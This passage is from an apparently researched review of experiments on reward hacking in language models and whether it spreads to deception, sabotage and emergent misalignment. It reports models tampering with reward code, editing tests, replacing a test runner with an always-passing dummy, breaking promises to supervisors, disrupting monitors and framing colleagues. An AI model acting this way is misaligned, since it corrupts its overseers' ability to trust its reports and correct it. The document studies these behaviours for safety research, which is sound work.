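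The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well, much as the threat of disqualification did with o3. But if the result holds up, a low rate of reward hacking on a test the model can recognise is weak evidence about what it does elsewhere.

OpenAI's low rates have a similar limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra may behave better. Still, a developer's newer models can get worse on one kind of misconduct even if they are improving on another.

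The forecast can't be tested if high rates of reward hacking confirm it and low rates only show that models have learned to hide their hacking. A fair test would use tasks that are at the limit of a model's ability, contain planted loopholes whose use software can detect, and are hard to distinguish from real work. If hacking rates on such tasks stayed near 1 percent as models improved, that would be strong evidence against the claim that more capable models hack more often.

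## Experiments on whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

Rewarding a model for cheating on programming tests could worsen its conduct well beyond those tests if, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expected, goals learned in training carry over to new situations. The model might instead stay honest everywhere else. Researchers have tested which happens by training models to reward hack and then observing them in settings that the training did not include.

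### From flattery to reward tampering

An early experiment studied reward tampering, the kind of hack that alters the scoring itself. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a series of training environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, a model earned reward for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. Anthropic then placed the model in a final setting, where it received no training, and gave it access to a version of its own code in which it could edit the function that computed its reward.

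The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the tampering in seven of those. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Anthropic trained the flattery away, tampering fell substantially but did not stop.

Anthropic had made tampering easy by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training and letting it plan in a hidden scratchpad. Tampering was still very rare, which was reassuring about the models of 2024. The result is less reassuring about later models, because only a year later METR caught o3, without any such preparation, replacing the code that checked its solutions.

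### From minor to serious harm

In December 2025 researchers published a dataset of 8,993 tasks for studying whether minor hacks lead to harmful ones. A language model wrote the tasks, and many have a scoring rule that a model can exploit by doing something forbidden. In one, a drone inspects a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot its camera records. The drone carries a welding torch, so it can earn more points by setting pallets alight. It can then delete the torch from its flight log before the grader checks it.

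The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate about 750 example answers to tasks where hacking did only minor harm. They then tested it on tasks where a successful hack did serious harm and had to escape detection. Its rate of successful hacking rose from 28 to 78 percent.

Half of those training tasks included some oversight, so the model had seen examples of evading it. The researchers therefore trained another copy only on tasks without oversight. Its rate of successful hacking on the serious, overseen tasks still rose from 23 to 50 percent. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed hardly any increase in the same test.

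Faulty tasks can't explain increases of this size, because human checkers found that 22 of 25 hackable tasks worked as intended. A more serious problem is that the tasks all have the same format, and the model is told in every prompt that it is undergoing RL and how the grader calculates reward. GPT-4.1 may have learned only to seek the highest score when it sees prompts like these. Even that narrow lesson could be dangerous in a real job, because a model can do serious harm in pursuit of a high score without being malicious.

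### Emergent misalignment

Some researchers have looked for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

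According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack drastically increased other misbehaviour in a model, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Other experiments have found less spread.

Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained by RL on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed changes to the tests, and it learned to hack about 80 percent of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to hack. The researchers then asked both copies 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Both scored 0 percent for misalignment.

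The hacking copy did get worse in two less dramatic ways. It was more often deceptive, giving confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. It also more often weakened human oversight by removing safety checks when doing so helped with its assigned objective, such as making a system more efficient. The effects of the hacking had therefore spread beyond programming, even though the copy scored zero on the main test.

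RL can produce full emergent misalignment when it rewards something worse than reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate advice or insecure code, it became broadly misaligned in several of the subjects they tried. They also found a possible reason in GPT-4o, where training on bad advice strengthens a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Adding that pattern to an ordinary model makes it misaligned, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduces the misalignment. GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking showed more of this pattern than a version trained on honest solutions, but less than the versions trained on bad advice. This may be because cheating on a unit test is weaker evidence of a bad character than telling someone never to see a doctor.

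### Attempts with open models

Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with models that anyone can download. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on difficult programming problems with three planted loopholes. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most of the training settings.

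In another version, the models learned about the loopholes beforehand from invented articles and papers. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team gave the Olmo models six tests of misconduct. The table shows the average over all six and the results of three.

| Training run | Average of six tests | Malicious answers to general questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
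|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The averages make the misconduct look broader than it was. In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for more than four fifths of the total. Some of the misconduct also had causes other than hacking. A version of Olmo 7B with no loopholes to exploit drifted towards misalignment too, and for Olmo 32B the invented documents raised the average before RL began.

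RL often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with a larger penalty, some models learned to hack while writing a chain of thought about solving the problem properly. These models showed less emergent misalignment, but their hacking would have been harder to catch by monitoring their reasoning.

Another 2026 experiment left out both the hints and the documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, discover hacks in varied programming environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. At one point it replaced the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success.

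The cheating spread to unfamiliar tasks, but unevenly. In a new environment that tested whether the model would use more processors than it was allowed, it cheated in a different way, by doing the long calculations before the timer started. Elsewhere, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Scores on the same six kinds of misconduct test were close to zero, apart from some monitor disruption by Kimi, which it had also shown before this training. Training GPT-OSS with a prompt that called hacking "profoundly unsafe" did not produce broader misalignment either, although the model kept hacking despite the prompt.

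Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. They warn that their training may have been too short or too narrow, and they consider the result almost no evidence against hacking leading to misalignment in future systems. A commenter on their post reported that several earlier private attempts to cause emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If that is right, the published experiments make emergent misalignment look easier to cause than it is.

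### Measuring reward-seeking

A model could also become reward-seeking without becoming malicious, meaning that it acts on its predictions of what its grader will reward. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to help its users behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It has four steps:

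1. Choose two ways of doing something that are equally good. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies hold opposite beliefs.
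4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what graders and users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested. They also had to teach the models that the grader and another party wanted different things, because models taught only one party's preference tended to assume that other parties shared it.

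A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as the grader gap:

grader gap = R(G: f, D: ¬f) − R(G: ¬f, D: f)

Here R is how often a copy shows feature f, such as using comprehensions. G is the grader, D is the opposing party, and ¬f is the alternative to f. The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader prefers f, and the second from the copy that believes the reverse. The following rates are invented:

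| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Leans towards users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |

Højmark and colleagues compare odds instead of rates when they average over several features, because the rate of a feature that already appears 98 percent of the time can rise by at most 2 percentage points. In the table's first row, the odds of a comprehension are 3.5 times as high in one copy as in the other.

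They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model had already favoured the grader. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training than for judging one model alone.

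#### The rise during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from an RL run for capability, with no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed much less, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

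To test honesty, another experiment required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When those preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time, a gap of 78 points. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

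The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion did not cause its dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did make it mostly honest. In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled in its chain of thought that the leadership condemned broken commitments, reasoned about what graders usually check, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. The early and late versions differed similarly in a test of whether the model would falsify reports to regulators.

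#### The effect of training a model to hack

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests during RL training on programming tasks. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the model built from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model built from Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, up from 2. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the increases.

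Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two open models to hack and found almost no broad misalignment. The training runs may have differed, but together the results suggest that hacking can make a model much more attentive to its grader without making it hostile to people. A test that checks only for malicious answers would miss that change.

### Turner's objection

The grader gap is relevant to Turner's objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that rewarding a behaviour need not create a desire for reward. Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce reward-seekers. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If a robot earns reward only by putting away rubbish, training favours wanting the rubbish put away as strongly as wanting the reward.

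The late versions of o3 changed their behaviour to suit grader preferences that they had learned about from fictional documents, and they did so more as RL continued, so they were not just repeating habits that had earned reward. This is compatible with Turner's theory, because a language model already has the concept of reward when RL begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Partly for this reason, Turner has since said that he considers models that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce them.

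Turner proposed testing whether a model would rather get reward without doing the task or do the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues did not give o3 that choice. In the tests of coding style, the model could do the job properly either way, and in the promise test the supposed grader rewarded finishing the job. o3 may therefore have followed the grader's preferences while still caring about the task. The tests also can't distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

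Those differences matter more for the risk of a takeover than for everyday honesty, because a model would need a strong and lasting reason to seize control of its own scoring. A model that keeps its promises mainly when it expects the grader to reward honesty can pass every honesty test and still deceive people when it thinks nobody is checking. A model with no interest in reward can also do damage, as in the incidents where Anthropic concluded that Claude was only trying to finish its task.

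### How closely the experiments resemble real training

Supervised fine-tuning is probably a poorer guide than RL to what happens when a company's model learns to hack. In fine-tuning, researchers choose the bad answers, and the model learns to imitate them whether or not it would have produced them itself. In RL, the model tries things for itself and receives only a score, which carries much less information. Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, but not when they learned to hack through RL. The large increases on the 8,993-task dataset may therefore overstate how far hacking would spread to other misconduct in ordinary training.

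Small RL experiments can instead understate how far hacking spreads to other misconduct. AI companies train for longer and on more varied tasks, and their models may be better at working out what a grader wants. A comparison of just two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, suggests that hacking spreads further in larger models. But in the British institute's experiments, Olmo 7B had higher average misconduct scores than Olmo 32B after learning from documents, and GPT-OSS 120b showed little increase in misconduct after learning to hack from prompts. Size alone does not predict how far hacking spreads, and the original model's character and earlier training may matter more.

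The o3 measurements come closest to real training because they use a production run at a leading company. But they cover only one run, mostly on short coding tasks, and OpenAI had not yet given the versions measured any safety training. Newer OpenAI models cheat far less on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks, so their training may have rewarded less hacking or corrected more of its effects. It may also have taught them that graders now penalise cheating, in which case they could rarely cheat and still have a large grader gap. Measuring the gap in those models would help distinguish these possibilities.
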